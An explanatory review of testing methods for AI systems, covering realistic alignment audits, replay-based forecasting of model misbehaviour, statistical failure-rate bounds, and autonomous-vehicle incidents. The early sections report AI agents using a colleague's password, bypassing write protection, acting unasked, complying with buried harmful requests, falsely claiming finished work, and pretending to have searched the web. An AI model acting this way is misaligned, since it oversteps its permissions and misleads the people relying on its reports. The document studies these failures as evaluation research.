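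Realism also changed which failures appeared. In the standard audits, much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour consisted of drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator about wrongdoing. The auditor had provoked these by giving blunt orders in scenarios where the model had nobody to consult. When the refined audits removed these conditions, GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels instead. In the refined audits, Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harmful requests buried in routine work, which it had refused when the standard auditor stated them openly. Opus 4.8 more often claimed to have done work it had not done, because the refined audits were longer and gave it more opportunities to do so. Using both kinds of audit will probably reveal more failure modes than using either alone.

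Part of the drop in concerning behaviour came from auditors straying from their briefs. In the audits of GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to the brief fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. When GPT-5.5 criticised a draft message, it took the purpose of the audit into account only 9% of the time, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. But concerning behaviour still fell in the audits that kept to the brief.

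### Continuing and replaying real conversations

Testers can avoid inventing most of a situation by starting from a real conversation. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 public coding sessions, cut each one at a suitable point, and had an auditor continue it for up to three exchanges. They looked for overeagerness, in which an agent goes beyond what the user asked for. In one scenario, the agent's password fails and a colleague's password is in a nearby file. In another, the file the agent needs to change is write-protected. In the last, the user only asks questions and doesn't request any changes.

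In a sample of 90 audits, the realism win rate was 0.42, almost the same as the 0.43 for the original sessions. Audits invented from scratch for the same scenarios scored 0.29. But the judge saw the real beginning along with the short continuation, and the choice of starting session accounted for 92% of the variation in win rate. The win rate therefore reflects the real part of the transcript more than the auditor's part. A stricter test would have a judge compare only what followed the cut.

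Lim and Neo ran 900 audits, covering three models and three scenarios. The failure rate ranged from 1% to 94%, depending mostly on the scenario. DeepSeek V4 Pro used the colleague's password most often, GPT-5.6 Terra most often got around the write protection, and Kimi K3 most often treated a question as an instruction. Because the worst model differed in each scenario, a tester who used only one would have ranked the models differently. The rates apply only once the situation has arisen. To estimate how often users would meet the failure, one also needs to know how often the situation arises, for example how often a colleague's password is available when the agent's own fails.

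Williams and colleagues estimate how often a new model will misbehave overall by replaying ordinary traffic. They take a random sample of conversations with an earlier model, remove everything after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models then check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers run the same checks on real traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were. The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations.

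For kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half between releases, replay correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. Predictions from OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct in 7 of 13, about what chance would give. Forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but assuming no change would probably give a high correlation too, because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than that assumption in only 11 of 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It was more accurate, however, in 8 of the 11 categories that changed most.

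The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay system and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. Replaying real conversations can therefore give a poor forecast if the tools around the model behave differently.

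Tools are a bigger problem for coding agents, because running an untested model on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a judge mistook the simulated session for the real one in only 11.6% of pairs. This rose to 49.5%, close to chance, when the simulating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

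Outside researchers rarely have access to private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that volunteers shared in return for free use of older OpenAI models. These forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of cases. This is fairly good for conversations that were two or three years old, but an auditor could not rely on it for a close comparison.

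Like random testing in the brightness example, replay can easily miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more often and correcting for the uneven sampling, but this cannot help with failures that depend on a tool or use that did not exist when the conversations took place. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) therefore presents replay as an addition to targeted tests and red-teaming.

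Targeted tests can miss serious failures too. In a 2026 alignment assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its pre-release audits had not warned it of misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the behaviour, including a misconfigured security exercise that has no solution within the rules. Ordinary conversations would seldom contain such a situation, so someone had to think of it, and Anthropic did so only after the incidents.

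## Judging from the failures found whether a system is fit to deploy

Developers can rarely wait for real incidents to expose every failure, so they have to decide whether to release a system based on a list of failures that is almost certainly incomplete. They often also have thousands of failing inputs whose importance is hard to compare.

### Why a count of failures is not a failure rate

A system that fails on 6,000 of the 10,000 inputs a search tries may still work very well in use, because the search picked inputs that were likely to fail. In the brightness example, the system fails on 2.3% of real scenes. A search that draws scenes from a bell curve centred on 2.25 instead of 0 will find about 6,000 failures in 10,000 tests. A search that keeps the centre at 0 but halves the spread will probably find none. The results differ only because the two searches choose inputs differently.

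For a decision about release, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, use the probability of failure in a situation drawn at random from real operation. If situations of kind $i$ make up a share $w_i$ of real operation, and the system fails in a share $\theta_i$ of them, this probability is

$$\theta = \sum_i w_i\,\theta_i$$

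A search is good at finding situations where $\theta_i$ is high, but it gives no information about $w_i$. Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems in which over 60% of the faults each caused a failure only once every 5,000 years of operation, on average. Fixing 100 such faults prevents one failure every 50 years, a tenth as many as fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years.

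Searching can still improve a system faster than random testing. If a weakness causes failures with probability $q$ in real use, $t$ random tests all miss it with probability $(1-q)^t$. If each test in a search hits it with probability $d$, that becomes $(1-d)^t$, so for the same number of tests the search is more likely to find the weakness whenever $d$ is greater than $q$. Ten thousand random tests miss region B of the brightness example about 10% of the time. A search with a 1% chance of hitting B on each test would miss it less than 5% of the time after 300 tests.

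### What a run without failures can prove

To estimate a failure rate, the tester needs independent draws from real use. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ draws is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is very close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If $n$ tests produce no failures, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the true failure rate is at most $3/n$, because at any higher rate fewer than one in 20 runs of $n$ tests would be free of failures. Showing that a system meets a target of one failure in a million therefore takes about 3 million tests without a failure. At one second per test, that is 35 days on one machine.

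A good system can also miss the target by chance. The table shows how often systems with different true failure rates would get through 3 million tests without a failure.

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3 million tests |
|---|---|
| 2 in a million | 0.2% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |
| 1 in 2 million | 22% |
| 1 in 10 million | 74% |
| 1 in 100 million | 97% |

A system twice as reliable as the target will usually fail this test, and a system ten times as reliable will fail it about a quarter of the time. A single failure in 3 million tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 1.6 in a million, and the tester then needs about 4.7 million tests in total, with no further failures, to support the target.

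The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. If an oracle misses half of all failures, 3 million tests with no detected failures support an upper bound on the failure rate of 2 in a million, instead of 1 in a million.

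Test inputs may also not be independent. Ten minutes of driving video at ten frames a second contains 6,000 frames, but most are nearly identical to the frame before, so counting each one as a separate test would make the evidence look far stronger than it is.

### When the bound stops applying

Suppose a car fails on 1 in 10,000 snowy trips and never on other trips. In the city where the company tests it, 0.2% of trips are snowy, so the overall failure rate is 1 in 5 million. The car has about a 55% chance of completing 3 million trips there without a failure. The company then expands to a city where 20% of trips are snowy. The same car fails on 1 in 50,000 trips there, which is 20 times the target rate.

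The original tests included only about 6,000 snowy trips. On their own, these support a bound of 1 in 2,000 for snow, and therefore about 1 in 10,000 for all trips in the new city. Testers can work this out before the expansion only if they record the conditions of each trip.

Changing the software has a similar effect. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires test evidence for a reliability claim to come from the same version of the software. Strictly, a team that retrains its network after 2.9 million tests without a failure has to start counting again.

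*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much of the old evidence a cautious assessor can keep. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter will drive there in summer with the same software. The assessor is already 80% confident that the failure rate in each season is at most 1 in 10,000, and 90% confident that summer is no worse than winter. The method calculates the lowest resulting confidence that the summer rate is at most 1 in 1,000, across every set of prior beliefs that fits these statements.

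After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, that confidence is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer scenarios would. Each old winter test therefore adds much less confidence than a new summer test. Most of the confidence comes from the assessor's initial beliefs, since 200 failure-free tests alone would support a bound no tighter than 1.5%.

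### Valid inputs that the training data lacked

Near-distribution testing is open to a similar objection, because a deployed system will meet valid inputs that the training data lacked.

*DistXplore* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) made this argument against earlier test generators. The paper shows altered pictures of digits, clothes and house numbers that a person can still recognise but that Dola and colleagues' density check rejects. Its generator, also called DistXplore, deliberately produces sets of pictures whose distributions are unlike that of the training data.

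DistXplore starts with 100 training pictures from one class, such as the digit 5, and chooses another class as a target, such as 6. It rotates, shifts or brightens the pictures, among other changes, with limits on how much it may alter them. It then compares the network's raw class scores for the altered 5s with its scores for real 6s, using a measure called maximum mean discrepancy. For sets of scores $x_1,\dots,x_m$ and $y_1,\dots,y_n$, this is

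$$\frac{1}{m^2}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,x_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j} k(x_i,y_j) + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} k(y_i,y_j)$$

Here $k$ is a similarity score, close to 1 for two nearly identical items and close to 0 for two very different ones. The result is small when items from different sets are about as similar to each other as items from the same set.

A genetic algorithm keeps 100 versions of the altered set, recombines the better ones and makes further random changes, for up to 30 rounds. As the discrepancy falls, the network responds to the 5s more and more as if they were 6s. DistXplore repeats this for all 90 pairs of classes. It also saves sets from earlier rounds for retraining, so the added pictures cover a range of distances from each target class.

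The published failure counts make DistXplore look vastly better than a generator that uses a VAE to stay within the training distribution.

| Network | DistXplore's failures | Seeds that failed | VAE generator's failures | Seeds that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-4, MNIST | 21,009 | 100% | 33 | 33% |
| LeNet-5, MNIST | 9,602 | 89% | 43 | 43% |
| VGG16, SVHN | 29,793 | 100% | 99 | 99% |
| ResNet-20, SVHN | 29,627 | 100% | 99 | 99% |

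On SVHN, DistXplore reports about 300 times as many failures as the VAE generator, but both made nearly every seed fail. The VAE generator's count is always its success rate multiplied by 100, so it apparently includes at most one failure for each of 100 seeds. DistXplore's count includes every failure from all 30 rounds and all 90 pairs. The difference on MNIST is real but much smaller than the difference in counts.

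Wang and colleagues also checked random samples of 10,000 failures from each network by eye and judged 95% to 99% of them valid, depending on the dataset. They report no separate figure for label preservation. A detector of suspicious inputs, which a developer might run alongside a deployed network, caught 97% to 100% of the VAE generator's failures but only 24% to 68% of DistXplore's. Failures like DistXplore's could therefore be harder to catch in use.

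The retraining experiment is more informative. The researchers retrained networks on failures from one generator and tested them on new failures from several others. The original network had misclassified every picture in these test sets. The table gives some of the results for VGG16 on CIFAR-10. Neuron coverage guides DeepHunter, while HDA is designed to generate inputs close to the training data.

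| Source of retraining failures | Accuracy on DistXplore's failures | On adversarial attacks | On DeepHunter's failures | On failures from distribution-aware generators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistXplore | 59% | 75% | 38% | 83% |
| PGD, an adversarial attack | 7% | 95% | 9% | 53% |
| DeepHunter | 36% | 66% | 37% | 73% |
| HDA | 4% | 60% | 6% | 51% |

Retraining on HDA's near-distribution failures corrected almost none of the failures from DistXplore or DeepHunter, partly because HDA adds noise, while the other two also rotate and shift pictures. The network could not learn about rotation from HDA's pictures. Comparing DistXplore with DeepHunter is fairer because both use the same alterations. Retraining on DistXplore's failures worked much better than retraining on DeepHunter's when the test set came from DistXplore (59% against 36%), but about the same when it came from DeepHunter (38%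 against 37%).

The paper reports an overall score of 83% for DistXplore on this network, but that figure matches only the last column. The four columns average 64%, which is still the highest in the comparison.

These results are good evidence that valid pictures far from the training data can expose weaknesses that tests close to that data miss. They do not show that deployed systems often receive such pictures.

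### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the system did.

The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the system classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, it switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other". Each switch erased the record of her movement, so the system repeatedly treated her as stationary or as travelling along the next lane. It did not detect the imminent collision until 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent hard braking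 for false alarms.

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. According to the NTSB, its design did not account for people crossing outside crosswalks. The car reported no sensor or system failures. It was on an approved route and within Uber's limits on speed, road type and weather, so the crash happened inside the system's operational design domain.

Uber's fleet had already driven that route about 50,000 times. Its records of 37 earlier crashes and incidents include no case of a test car hitting a pedestrian. Even if all those drives had used the same software, 50,000 drives without such a collision would support an upper bound of only about 1 in 17,000 on the probability of one per drive.

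The crash had several causes. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the human operator, who was supposed to watch the road, being distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. It also described a gap in the system's design, but did not establish what the training data contained. Still, people often cross city streets away from crosswalks, and a tester who counted only the situations the design assumed as valid inputs would have left these pedestrians out of the tests.

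### Which unusual inputs are worth the effort

The usual reply is that studying failures on inputs nobody will meet wastes effort. If people take 15 seconds to label a clear picture, then even at that speed, labeling 3,000 failures on strangely rotated photographs would take over 12 hours. Retraining on such failures can also do harm. In Berend's experiment, retraining on failures far from the data sharply reduced accuracy on other failures.

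The reply is right about inputs that are rare in use, but an input can be rare in the training data and common in use. The Uber system was not designed to handle a pedestrian in the middle of the road, though this was an ordinary sight for a human driver. A photograph rotated by 70 degrees is equally far from the training data whether it comes from a camera bolted to a car or from a phone, but it may be very unlikely from the car and quite likely from the phone.

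It therefore makes sense to ask how each unusual condition could arise and how often. Weather records, traffic counts and accident reports can help when the training data doesn't show this. If nobody can think of a way for the condition to occur, the failure can wait. A failure that could kill someone but whose frequency is unknown probably deserves attention before a harmless one that happens every day.

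### What safety standards and regulators require

Testers can start from an operational design domain, which doesn't depend on the training data. The NTSB traces the idea to a 2016 US federal policy, under which the domain should cover at least the speed range, roadways, geographic area and environmental conditions. But a list of conditions doesn't include how often each one occurs, so testers can't calculate a failure rate from it. Uber's limits also left out the behaviour of pedestrians, though they covered the road and the weather.

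*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) summarises the main standards for road vehicles. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic parts, while ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 extends both to parts that use AI, and UL 4600 gives a structure for examining the evidence behind a safety claim.

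ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers cases like the Tempe crash, in which every sensor worked but the design was inadequate. The standard divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, then evaluate known and unknown hazardous scenarios separately. Searching for failures helps them evaluate the known hazards by adding ones that were previously unknown. To evaluate the hazards still undiscovered, they can use random draws from real use, which put an upper bound on the risk those hazards add.

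The 2022 edition is still current. ISO began a study for a working draft of its replacement on 3 July 2026.

Standards do not replace a regulator's own judgement. In 2019, the NTSB found that US federal guidance provided no way to evaluate an automated driving system. Regulators can also act after release, and one current case depends on whether a software update fixed a known failure.

### Whether a repair removes the failure mode

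In November 2025, Waymo finished updating its cars to stop them from passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. A year later, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened a query into whether the fix was adequate. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and is not a finding of fault. Waymo says it has received no citations for passing stopped school buses since March.

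The number of incidents after the update does not show whether the failure rate rose or fell unless one also knows how many stopped school buses the cars encountered before and after it, and whether people became more likely to report incidents. The failure mode may also have more than one cause. In a January 2026 incident described in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), the car stopped and prompted a remote worker to say whether the bus had its signals on. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past.

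After the Tempe crash, Uber told investigators that its new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019). That is encouraging, but a replay of a known failure is the easiest test for a repaired system to pass. The same problem affects retrained networks, which can memorise the pictures they failed on, so *Context-Aware Fuzzing for Robustness Enhancement of Deep Learning Models* (2024) recommends testing them on failures that were not used in retraining.

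Tests of this kind usually show that retraining repairs a failure mode only partly. In Aghababaeyan and colleagues' experiment, retraining on some of the failures in a cluster corrected about two-thirds of the others. Retraining on BayesWarp's failures improved ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point, which is little evidence of whether any particular failure mode was fixed.

Repairs can also create failures elsewhere. In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded* (2024), researchers retrained the final layer of image classifiers on selected failures. A new search then found fewer failures overall, but also new, smaller concentrations of failures under other image alterations.

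The damage was much greater in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026). The researchers' model for interpreting a language model's internal features failed to express 11.6% of about 2,000 features. Retraining it on text that activated the missed features fixed 26 of them and broke 304. In another version, the researchers grouped the failures and kept some groups out of retraining. The table shows the share of features that the model failed to express.

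| Features | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 195 failures used in retraining | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| 49 failures from groups kept out | 89.8% | 98.0% |
| 1,754 other features | 0.9% | 32.3% |

Mixing in features that the model already handled well limited the last figure to 22.9%, but did not fix any more of the failures. This is an unusual kind of model, so the result may not carry over to image classifiers. But it shows that a team could badly mislead itself by checking only the 26 features it had fixed.

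For very small tasks, researchers can test every possible input. *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (2026) does this for networks that count or sort short lists of symbols. One counting network was right on all but 42 of 335,922 inputs, an accuracy of 99.99%, but it failed on all six lists in which a single symbol appeared seven times. In one comparison, networks trained on extra failure cases averaged 15 failures, compared with 11 for networks with ordinary training. One repair succeeded, but the researchers picked it from about 30 exploratory runs and do not consider it reliable.

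Retraining on failures is therefore worth trying, but the developer should treat the result as a new system. It should be tested on fresh examples of the old failure mode, the tests that the previous version passed, and a new random sample of inputs from real use.

### What a test report should contain

The evidence is easiest to judge if the tester keeps three sets of tests separate, because a combined pass rate would depend mostly on how many tests came from each set.

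| Test set | Source of inputs | What the results can support |
|---|---|---|
| Typical | Independent draws from recent use | An overall failure rate, or a bound of $3/n$ |
| Rare | Uncommon conditions within the operational design domain, chosen on purpose | A failure rate for each condition |
| Shifted | Valid conditions that the training data lack | A list of failure modes, often with unknown frequency |

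For each failure mode, the report should give its severity, how often the conditions for it arise, and how often the system fails under them. Multiplying the two rates gives an estimate of how often the failure will happen. The figures below are invented, for a car that is allowed at most one serious failure per 100,000 trips.

| Failure mode | Failures found by search | Trips with the condition | Failure rate in that condition | Failures per 100,000 trips | Severity |
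|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses brake lights in low sun | 40 | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 2 | Serious |
| Drives into standing water | 12 | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 5 | 1 | Serious |
| Stops for a plastic bag | 900 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 | 100 | Minor |
| Misreads a pedestrian with a mirrored umbrella | 3,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 2 | 0.005 | Serious |

The umbrella failure accounts for most of the failures found but almost none of the serious risk. The other two serious failure modes add up to 3 per 100,000 trips, so the car is not fit to deploy. Fixing the low-sun failure would bring the total down to about 1, which leaves no room for undiscovered failure modes. The company could also keep the car off the road when the sun is low, if it can reliably predict or detect those conditions.

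The tester can check this list against the typical set. In 300,000 random trips, the listed failure modes should cause about 9 serious failures. If the tester sees 20, more than half of the serious risk may come from failure modes missing from the list or from conditions more common than the tester assumed. Importance sampling can make the estimates for rare conditions more precise if the tester reweights the results.

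People should check a random sample of the reported failures in each mode. If they confirm 130 out of 200, the tester should multiply that mode's estimated failure rate by 0.65, give or take about 0.07. They should also check a sample of the passes. If they find no missed failures among 300 passes, up to 1% of passes could still be wrong, which is far too many when the target is one failure in a million. Serious failures therefore need a more reliable oracle, such as a recorded collision.

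The type of each failure matters as well as the total. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a safety monitor that makes 50,000 decisions and gets four wrong, with two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log recorded only the total, all four could have been missed dangers, and the 95% upper bound on the rate of missed dangers would be about 1.8 per 10,000 decisions instead of 1.3. They show that even attempts to use such incomplete records cautiously can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions. Needless interventions are also hard to identify. Once a car has braked, nobody can see what would have happened otherwise, so someone has to reconstruct it from the data recorded before the intervention.

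Finally, the report should list what the tester excluded and why. This includes inputs that a validity check rejected, conditions the simulator or generator could not produce, and situations the design assumes will not happen. Automated validators make mistakes, so people can check a sample of the rejected inputs. If a check rejected 400 tests and people can confidently label 30 of a random 100, about 120 valid tests are missing from the results. For the Uber car, an entry such as "pedestrians outside crosswalks: not tested" would have given a reviewer a specific reason to question the release. The report should also name the software version and the places and seasons the tests covered, so a later reader can tell when its failure rates no longer apply.
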